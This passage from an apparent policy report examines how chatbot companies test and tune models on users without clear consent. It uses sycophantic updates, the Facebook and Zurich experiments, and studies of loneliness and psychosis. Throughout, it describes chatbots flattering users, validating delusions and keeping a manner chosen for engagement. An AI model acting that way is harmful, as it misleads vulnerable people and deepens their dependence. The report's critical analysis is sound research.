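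*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a more useful test than the strength of the bond, which it treats as harmless in itself. The test is whether someone can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes and goes on to suffer lasting distress or disruption to daily life. To apply this test, outside researchers would have to recruit people before an update and follow them for months afterwards. A company already has the chats from before and after each update, so it could identify struggling users long before anyone else.

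## Can users consent to being tested and tuned on?

A company accused of experimenting on its users can answer that they agreed to it when they signed up, but a user might agree to three separate things. The company might train on their chats, randomly assign them a version of the chatbot in an experiment, or influence them with a conversational manner it kept because of its effect on people. Someone could easily accept one of these and refuse another. A novelist might want to keep a manuscript out of the training data but be glad to try a new tone, while someone who happily donates their chats might hate the idea of a chatbot tuned to bring them back.

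### What people agree to when they sign up

Companies are most open about training. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to use people's chats to develop and improve its services, and explains how to opt out of training. The opt-out has an exception that is easy to miss. If people who have opted out rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A thumbs-down for one clumsy sentence could therefore let OpenAI train on an hour-long conversation about someone's marriage.

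Anthropic treats ratings in much the same way. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may use it to "conduct research, study user behavior, and train our AI models", after first separating it from the user's ID. The training opt-out does not cover ratings, according to Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, as archived by the tracking site ConductAtlas.

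OpenAI's terms don't mention experiments or A/B tests. OpenAI says only that it may change its services for reasons that include "the usual course of developing" them. It promises 30 days' notice before changing the terms in ways that seriously disadvantage users, but this promise doesn't cover changes to the chatbot's manner. Meta has been a little more explicit, telling users in its 2025 Facebook terms that its research includes testing new features.

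European law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use the data without asking, provided that people's rights don't outweigh its reasons. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for research, product improvement and training, but on consent for personalised ads. It therefore lets European users decide whether their past chats affect the ads they see, but doesn't ask them whether their reactions to praise may affect how much praise the chatbot gives.

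| What a user might agree to | What OpenAI tells users | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training on their chats | It may do this | Change a setting and don't rate answers |
| Being in an experiment | It does research and improves its services; no mention of A/B tests | Stop using the product; in Europe, object to the use of their data |
| Being influenced by a manner selected for its effect | Nothing | Stop using the product |

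OpenAI's closest match to the last row is a warning that answers may be wrong and that users must check them. But checking facts won't protect users from flattery, which can influence them without a single false statement.

### The conditions of informed consent

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) recount in *Can AI be Consentful?* how consent became central to medical ethics after the Second World War. To give valid consent, a person must be capable of deciding, have and understand adequate information, and choose freely. European data law also requires that consent be specific to a purpose and that people be able to withdraw it. Pistilli and Trevelin apply these conditions to personal data and conclude that consent to AI training falls short of them. Consent to experiments and influence falls even further short.

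ChatGPT users can't learn from OpenAI's terms which tests they are in or what the company will count as success. They also agree not to extract answers automatically or try to discover the models' underlying components, so running a script to work out which version they have might break the rules. One kind of test is visible to users, when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. They know they are giving an opinion, but not that their choices may make the chatbot more flattering for everyone.

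Even someone who reads every word will find it hard to understand what they are agreeing to, because much depends on what the company means by "improve". In April 2025, HH was an improvement by OpenAI's metrics, so a user who had agreed to help improve ChatGPT had, on a literal reading, agreed to help produce HH. Some users also lack the capacity to decide. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, and a person who thinks the radio is sending them messages can't sensibly weigh up a test of a more agreeable chatbot.

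Using a chatbot is voluntary in one sense, but the main rivals run tests too, and a user attached to a companion gives up more by leaving. The default setting also matters, because many people never change it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported that in 2025 Anthropic moved from training on chats only if users opted in to training on them unless users opted out. Existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude after 8 October, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. That is better than changing the default silently, since everybody at least saw the question, but the choice covered only training, not testing.

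Withdrawal is the hardest condition of consent to meet. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that a company can't easily remove one person's influence from a trained model without retraining it. Tuning raises a bigger problem, because someone who opts out still gets a chatbot that other people's reactions have shaped.

Opting out can even make that chatbot worse. Suppose 55 of every 100 users prefer frank answers and 45 prefer flattering ones, and the company follows the majority. The users who dislike flattery are probably also warier of the company. If 11 of those 55 opt out and stop rating answers, while everyone else keeps rating, the company counts 44 votes for frankness and 45 for flattery. It will then tune the chatbot to flatter everyone, including the people who opted out.

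### When telling people would change the result

Companies have a serious objection to asking users for consent before a test. Suppose a company wants to test whether a warmer chatbot makes people return more often. If it tells users that their chatbot is now warmer and that it is tracking whether they come back, some will resist and others will be curious, so the test will no longer measure the effect of warmth alone. The company also cannot tell users how the warmer version will affect their lives, because nobody knows yet.

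Not knowing what effect a test will have only partly excuses a company from explaining the test to users. When patients join a drug trial, nobody knows which drug is better, but doctors still tell them what the trial compares, what the known risks are, that their treatment will be chosen at random and what the researchers will measure. A company knows most of this before an A/B test starts, including its metric. It could tell everyone in the test, "We are comparing two styles of answer and will keep the one that brings people back more often," without revealing which style each person gets.

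Both groups would read the same notice, so much of its effect would cancel out when the company compared them. Some might remain, because users who know the goal may become suspicious of warmth in particular. But if a manner brings people back only while they don't know why the company chose it, it comes close to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation. Consent therefore often matters most in the tests that a notice would spoil.

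Many tests would probably still work if users were notified about them. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and clear labels had little, if any, effect on people's choices. This supports running tests openly, but it also means that a notice alone may give people little protection.

Academics often ask people for consent to take part in a study and explain its full purpose later. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot an opinion and either an extroverted or an introverted manner. Participants found it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but matching their personality had little or no such benefit.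 A company might want this sort of finding for tuning a chatbot. The researchers obtained it from people who had agreed to take part, and debriefed them all afterwards.

A company can't ask about every test separately. A user in 300 tests a year who spent half a minute on each notice would spend two and a half hours reading them, and most people would soon click without reading. The company could instead ask once about a type of test, such as tests of the chatbot's manner, and publish the results later. It could also ask for volunteers, which seems feasible because OpenAI promised, after withdrawing HH, to sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase to its testing. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and a version that does them no harm may still harm someone who would never have signed up.

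### Facebook and Zurich

The best-known dispute over consent to a product test began in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* in the journal PNAS. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the emotional posts in the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer positive posts from their friends and others saw fewer negative ones. The researchers then counted emotional words in what these people wrote.

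The effects were tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured only the words people posted, so it doesn't show that anyone became unhappy.

Many people were angry anyway, mostly because Facebook had tried to change their mood without asking. The researchers had written that agreeing to Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. The editor of PNAS published an expression of concern, writing that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". The journal did not retract the paper, and it noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not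 have to follow the federal rules for research on people.

Kramer, who worked at Facebook, explained afterwards that the company ran the study to examine the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. The company was also concerned that friends' negative posts might put people off visiting Facebook. Facebook could use the same data to benefit its users or itself.

In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, starting in November 2024, on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. The researchers also falsely told the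 AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers argued that a test of AI persuasion would be realistic only if people didn't know about it. They reported in a draft paper that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human commenters, but decided not to publish after the outcry. The university warned the lead researcher. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible, but the advice was not binding.

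The Zurich case is only a partial precedent, because much of the offence came from the false identities, and people who use ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI. It is still odd that the researchers' paper went unpublished over some 1,700 comments, while a company can test a new manner for its chatbot on millions of people without having to tell anyone. Companies may even have learned the wrong lesson from the two scandals. Facebook got into trouble because it published, and a company that runs the same tests without publishing avoids the criticism.

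### The case for testing without asking

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, thinks much of the outrage over such experiments is confused. A company that changes its product for everyone, with no comparison group, also tries something unproven on people who haven't consented, but it doesn't find out what effect the change had. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer called the habit of worrying about the experiment and overlooking the untested practice "the A/B illusion".

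In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) then showed how common this reaction is, using 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the safety steps that prevent infections, either by printing them on the doctors' badges or by hanging up a poster. Most people found either plan acceptable, but many objected when the director proposed to assign patients at random to one or the other and see which saved more lives.

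The pattern appeared in areas from health care to self-driving cars, and education and scientific literacy didn't weaken it. Some people thought a policy for half the population needs consent but the same policy for everybody does not. Others assumed experts already know what works, or ought to. No single reason accounted for the whole effect.

Other researchers dispute how general this aversion to experiments is. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people disliked a company's experiment about as much as they disliked the worse of the two policies it tested. On their account, people who object to a test of a flattering chatbot may be objecting to the chatbot rather than to the test.

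Meyer's argument is strong against a ban on testing. A ban would leave users with companies' untested guesses, and it would prevent tests that protect people, such as checking whether a new model responds better to someone in crisis. Asking for consent could weaken those tests if the people most at risk were the least likely to volunteer.

But the hospital measures how many patients survive, which is what patients care about. Chatbot companies often measure something else, and how much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation described earlier between a version's effect on the metric and its effect on users' welfare. Suppose a company has two versions and no idea which is better for users. If it releases one without testing, the expected change in welfare is zero compared with the average version. If it tests both on a large scale and keeps the winner, the winner will be about 0.56 standard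 deviations above average on the metric, so the expected change in welfare is 0.56 × ρ.

| What the test measures | ρ | Untested choice | Tested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome users care about, as in the hospital | 1 | 0 | +0.56 |
| A fairly good substitute | 0.3 | 0 | +0.17 |
| A metric that is somewhat bad for users | −0.3 | 0 | −0.17 |

Testing is better for users than guessing when ρ is positive, so Meyer is right in that case that people should welcome it. But users would be better off if the company chose at random when ρ is negative.

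The test itself does no more harm on average than an untested release. Half the participants get each version, so each person faces the same odds as if the company had picked one at random. The damage comes later, when everybody gets the winning version. Even if every person in the test of HH had signed a consent form, that would have done nothing for everyone else who got it afterwards.

Consent to being in a test is therefore a poor safeguard on its own. A company could get permission from every participant and still tune its chatbot against its users' interests, and it could run a valuable safety test without anyone's consent. Users would gain more from knowing what the company selects for, because this affects everyone who uses the resulting chatbot.

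### Whether users notice

Users might not need a consent form if they could tell when a company had tuned a chatbot to please them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum spot flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 by searching for words related to sycophancy, then read closely for themes.

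Some users devised sensible tests. One fed ChatGPT deliberately bad ideas for a start-up, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person, asked the same question in several ways to see whether the answer changed, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Many simply noticed stock phrases, such as "beautiful" for an ordinary question at the start of a reply.

These methods work best when people already know the answer, or at least know that their idea is bad. They are much less useful to someone deciding whether to leave a partner. Comparing chatbots doesn't fully solve this, since chatbots from two companies that train on approval may both flatter the user.

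Noshin and colleagues also found that people tried to fix the problem. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions, such as one telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Some users asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they wanted, and others skipped the compliments, switched to a rival chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. A few felt that the customisation options made the model less intelligent.

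Some users didn't want sycophancy fixed. By a rough count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% negative. People who were isolated or dealing with trauma often valued the affirmation, and some credited it with saving their lives. A user who knows that a chatbot flatters them and wants the flattery to continue comes closer to consenting to the influence than someone who only accepted the terms. But others in the study described their attachment to ChatGPT's validation as an addiction, so wanting more of it isn't always a free choice.

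The study can't show what share of users notice flattery, because the researchers searched for people who were already talking about it. The figures come from word lists, which miss some discussions and wrongly include others.

Users can also notice flattery without knowing that a company has changed something, or why. Some users in the study blamed training on human ratings, some suspected a deliberate plan to keep people engaged, and others thought the chatbot was only mirroring its users. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and versions after May as too agreeable, but OpenAI had released its most flattering version in April and withdrawn it within days.

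## What happens when one change reaches a whole population?

An update that made ChatGPT slightly more agreeable might hardly matter to any one user, but more than a billion people would receive it. Scale adds to the risk in three ways. A tiny shift in everyone can push many people past the point where harm begins. People who rely on the same chatbot make the same mistakes at the same time. And the company may train its next model on ratings from people the last model has already changed.

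### Small shifts and rare harms

Suppose a trait such as suspicion of other people follows a normal distribution, and anyone more than 3 standard deviations above the average comes to harm. About 0.135% of people are past that point. If an update moves everyone up by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to 0.159%. The typical user moves only from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 52nd, which nobody would notice. But among 800 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, the update adds about 190,000 cases. With today's 1.2 billion users, it would add nearly 290,000.

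The table shows how the result depends on where harm begins.

| Harm begins at | Share before | Share after | Rise in cases | Extra cases in 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.28% | 2.56% | 12% | 2.3 million |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 0.159% | 18% | 190,000 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | 0.0039% | 23% | 6,000 |

All the extra cases are people who were already within 0.05 standard deviations of the threshold. If harm increases gradually instead of starting at that threshold, the update has made these people slightly worse off, along with everyone else, which is much less serious than 190,000 new illnesses. The calculation is most worrying for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a stay in hospital.

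Just as many extra people would cross the line at 3 standard deviations if the average stayed the same and the spread of the trait grew by 1.7%. A chatbot could cause this by making trusting users more trusting and suspicious users more suspicious, and a company that checked only the average would see no change.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have chats that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that comes to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, and OpenAI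 warned that its systems wrongly flag some people.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people would have psychosis even without chatbots, and some of them use ChatGPT, so the count would be well above zero even if ChatGPT helped all of them. Illness can also lead to chatbot use. Someone who can't sleep and has frightened their friends away may talk to ChatGPT all night. Researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of ChatGPT, or none, to measure its effect.

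Comparing psychosis diagnoses from before and after ChatGPT's release would be misleading. In Ontario, new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose by about 60% between 1997 and 2023, according to ReachMD's *Rising Rates of Psychosis in Younger Generations* (2026). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the end of that period. Daniel Myran, one of the researchers, says in uOttawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* that nobody yet knows what is driving the increase.

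In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described a chatbot making their psychosis worse. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who had used chatbots without harm.

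OpenAI's estimate and the hospital estimate measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that the two converge. OpenAI counted everyone who showed signs in one week, whatever the cause. The hospital count covers more than three years and includes only patients whose doctors recorded a link with a chatbot, so it misses anyone whose doctor never asked. The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, since more than half of the study period fell after its release and many more people were using chatbots by then.

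Collections of cases give more detail but don't show how common harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 submitted reports of harm linked to chatbots. Delusions were clearly present in 102, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. About a third of all the reports mentioned earlier mental illness. Nobody knows how many similar people used a chatbot without coming to harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

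### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

If many people ask different advisers how much to save, some advice will be too high and some too low, and the errors will partly cancel out. Suppose each of n advisers makes an error with variance s², and any two advisers' errors have correlation r. The average of all n errors then has variance

s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]

The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s², divided by n². This simplifies to s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]. The first term in the brackets shrinks as more advisers join, but the second stays at r. The table gives the typical error of the average as a share of one adviser's typical error.

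| Correlation (r) | 10 advisers | 100 advisers | 1 million advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, a million advisers are no better than ten independent ones. The case where everyone asks one chatbot is near the bottom row but not on it, because the chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question.

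Each person may still get better advice than before. If human advisers' savings advice is typically off by 10% of a household's income and the chatbot's by only 5%, most households would be wise to switch. But across 10,000 households, the human advisers' independent errors would average out to about 0.1%, while the chatbot's shared error would stay at 5%, so the country as a whole could save far too much or too little.

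If 1,000 people each have a 5% chance of getting bad advice, the expected number who get it is 50, whether or not they share an adviser. With separate advisers, the actual number will usually be between 36 and 64. With one shared answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The difference hardly matters if the advice is about which novel to read, but it matters a great deal if it is about whether to take their money out of a bank.

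Hiring is the standard example in the research. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If they judge independently, all ten will reject the same good applicant about once in 10 million cases, compared with one in five if they use the same system. But later work by Peng and Garg found a shared rule can also help applicants work out which jobs they could get.

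A second company's chatbot may not give an independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It also simulates a job market to study what happens when employers screen applicants with the same model or with different ones.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement between models is too much depends on how much one would expect without any shared influence. For example, if two unrelated models each get 80% of questions right, they should both be right or both be wrong 68% of the time. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest, they still score 80% overall but match 76% of the time, purely because some questions are easier than others.

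A shared error in the models also has to reach people before it does damage. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looks for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and later find out whether they were right. It reports that AI models make correlated errors, but that these pass into human forecasts only to a limited extent. The result is encouraging, but the setting is favourable, because forecasters who compete on accuracy have unusually good reasons to check a chatbot's answer.

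### Whether people are becoming more alike

The evidence of convergence is stronger for writing than for opinions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes experiments in which writers who used a language model produced more similar essays. In another experiment, ideas from a model improved each story but made the stories more alike. People who used a model to come up with ideas also converged as a group, although each felt more productive. Users who judged the tool only by their own work would have no reason to complain.

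According to the same review, these controlled studies only partly support the claim that chatbots make writing homogeneous. The review also cites Sourati and colleagues, who analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made style more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged. Losing some variety in style matters, but much less than it would if everybody had begun to make the same arguments.

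Competition between companies may not prevent people's writing from becoming more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which writing converged even though the models came from different companies. It also reports that students who enjoyed writing before they used AI tend to combine its output with their own thinking, whereas those who struggled are more likely to adopt its text wholesale. The loss of variety may therefore be greatest among people who find writing hard, who also have the most to gain from help.

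According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. These comparisons show what would happen if people copied everything, but little about students who accept some suggestions and reject others. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull writers towards similar ideas, while several specialised ones could expose them to a wider range but also distract them.

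The chatbots in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did not bring people's views on policy closer together, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income had very little effect. Neither result suggests that ordinary use is making people agree with one another.

### When changed users train the next model

Ratings of a chatbot partly reflect how earlier versions have changed users' tastes, and this effect could add up over several models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users want a chatbot that scores 50 out of 100 for agreeableness. Agreeable answers earn slightly better ratings in the moment, so training on ratings produces a chatbot that scores 55. As users get used to it, their tastes move a fifth of the way towards it, to 51. The next model then scores 56 and moves their tastes to 52. After ten models, users want 60 and the chatbot scores 64.

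The company would have trouble noticing the drift in its users' tastes, because at each release its chatbot would be only 5 points more agreeable than they wanted at the time. An A/B test wouldn't reveal the drift either, because both groups' tastes would already have changed.

Friends, colleagues and ordinary disappointments also shape people's tastes, and may reverse some of the drift. The accumulated drift levels off at 10 points if people lose a tenth of it between one model and the next, and at 2 points if they lose half. The danger therefore depends on how much of a person's life the chatbot takes up, and should be greatest for people with few others to talk to.

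*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a feedback loop in which writers adapt to a shared language model that may also learn from them. Depending on how the system works, writers may converge on one norm or settle into separate styles. If everyone moved 5% of the way towards a common style with each new model, the differences between them would shrink by about 40% over ten models. A chatbot that adapted to each person could preserve those differences, but it might also reinforce people's bad habits.

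Experiments support parts of the loop. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 people. Over three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

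OpenAI trained GPT-4o on choices of this sort. But a preference for sycophancy doesn't show that earlier sycophancy caused it. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the extra appeal of a warm chatbot faded with use, which would slow the loop. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same people through several models and know what the company trained each one on.

### A month of chatbot use

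*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

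In an early version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used the voice versions ended up less lonely than those who used text, after adjusting for how long they talked. But the voices made people talk longer, with participants averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. The revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

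People who used ChatGPT more had worse results, including more loneliness and less time with other people. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have more to say to a chatbot. A 12-month study in four English-speaking countries found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may in turn make them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). The MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what using one does overall.

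A larger French experiment included such a comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, showed more signs of depression, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part and that the AI group rated their conversations as pleasant. A company that looked only at those ratings would have concluded that the conversations helped people.

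Other trials conflict on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that De Freitas and colleagues found AI companions eased it as much as interacting with a person did. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment with students in which only those who texted another student, not those who texted a chatbot, became less lonely. Some of the disagreement may be due to what the chatbot replaces. A housebound person with nobody to call may benefit, but someone who would otherwise have had dinner with a friend may be worse off.

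### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 sites. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected were relationships or personal reflection.

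Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. They did not work significantly more or less, and neither their mood nor their wider well-being changed significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

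Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. People can lose this contact even when a chatbot doesn't flatter them or try to keep them talking, because an accurate answer to a practical question is enough to replace a phone call. A company that measures how often people come back will count this as a success.

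The evidence is fairly weak. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own social outcomes. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, although the result was similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*.

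The trial also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. And the few hundred people who gave it up had friends who still had it. If everyone stopped at once, more of those friends might call to ask for a recipe, so the effect on a whole population could be larger than the effect in the trial.

### What an average hides

An average effect of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed a little or that a few people changed a lot. Suppose using AI raises loneliness by that much on average, and severe harm begins 3 standard deviations above the original average. The number of people past that threshold depends heavily on how the effect is distributed.

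| How the same average effect could arise | Severe cases per million people |
|---|---|
| No effect on anyone | 1,350 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.1 | 1,870 |
| 10% move up by 1, the rest stay where they are | 3,490 |
| 20% move up by 1, 10% move down by 1, the rest stay where they are | 5,500 |

The last row has four times as many severe cases as a population with no effect, even though one person in ten benefits a great deal. If a trial reports only the average, readers can't distinguish between the last three rows.

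Zhao and colleagues found some signs that giving up AI for 14 days affected people differently. About 42% of participants' comments described little or no change in their social lives, another 42% described an improvement, and 9% described mixed or worse results. People with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they stopped, but people who used it for more hours a day did not benefit more. A rule that limited daily use might therefore miss the people with the most to gain from a break.

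Trials of this size can't detect rare harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% a week, a group of 981 people would include, on average, less than one person with signs of psychosis or mania. It is therefore not reassuring that the MIT trial reported no such harm.

### How scale helps users

The same arithmetic applies to changes that help users. With the threshold for harm at 3 standard deviations, an update that moved everyone 0.05 standard deviations away from harm would prevent about 165,000 cases among 800 million people, and nobody would notice that change either. A shared adviser also spreads good advice very quickly when it is right, and a company that finds a mistake can correct it for everybody at once.

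In October 2025, for example, OpenAI released a safety update to GPT-5 after working with more than 170 clinicians. The company estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in several kinds of sensitive conversation. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 27% to 92%. A single update made these changes, whereas retraining thousands of therapists would take years. However, the figures describe ChatGPT's replies, not their effects on the people who read them, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

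A very large user base also makes rare harms easier to find. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% in the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, a company would need about 1.1 million people per version, roughly a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. By comparison, Vanderbilt's doctors recorded 28 relevant cases in more than three years. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations and followed some 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months.

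However, the company has to decide to look for signs of harm. In spring 2025, when ChatGPT was at its most flattering, OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and was not yet searching their conversations for signs of distress. It has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

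## What can companies, regulators and outside researchers do about it?

The asymmetry has four parts: what the company knows, its power to optimise, the difference between its interests and its users', and the users' lack of consent. Most proposals address only one or two of them. Advance notice of an update, for example, gives users some of the company's knowledge, but the company can still choose the update for reasons that don't serve them.

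| Measure | Part of the gap it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that can block a launch | Interests | Outsiders can't see the results |
| Rewards from later judgement | Interests | Outcomes that take years to appear |
| Limits on engagement metrics | Power to optimise | Another metric can stand in for engagement |
| User-set personality | Consent | People may choose what harms them |
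| Notice of changes | Knowledge | Users still don't learn the effects |
| Data portability | Consent | The rival may tune its chatbot the same way |
| Researchers' access to data | Knowledge | Researchers can't stop a release |
| A legal duty of loyalty | Interests | Someone must decide what users' interests are |

### Safeguards inside the company

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised that tests of a model's behaviour could block a launch. It has since published some of these tests, including one for emotional reliance, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). How much such a test protects users depends on how well it tracks their welfare.

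The company in the earlier example picks the best of ten versions by a metric that is somewhat bad for users (ρ = −0.3). It could instead discard the five versions that do worst on a test of welfare, then pick the best of the remaining five by its metric. The table gives approximate results in standard deviations.

| Correlation between the test and users' welfare | Expected welfare change | Company's gain on its metric |
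|---|---|---|
| No test | −0.46 | 1.54 |
| 0 (a useless test) | −0.35 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.07 | 1.04 |
| 1 (a perfect test) | +0.60 | 0.91 |

Even a mediocre test removes the expected harm, which is encouraging because nobody has a perfect one. But the company also loses about a third of its gain on the metric, which will matter to a company that is losing users to a rival.

The calculation also assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the metric. If people judge the versions by how much they enjoy the answers, a flattering version will do well on both the test and the metric, so the test will hardly help. The April 2025 A/B test had this weakness.

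Someone also needs the authority to act on a bad test result. OpenAI's testers felt that HH was off, but managers released it anyway. A test is a stronger safeguard if the person who can stop the launch isn't responsible for growth.

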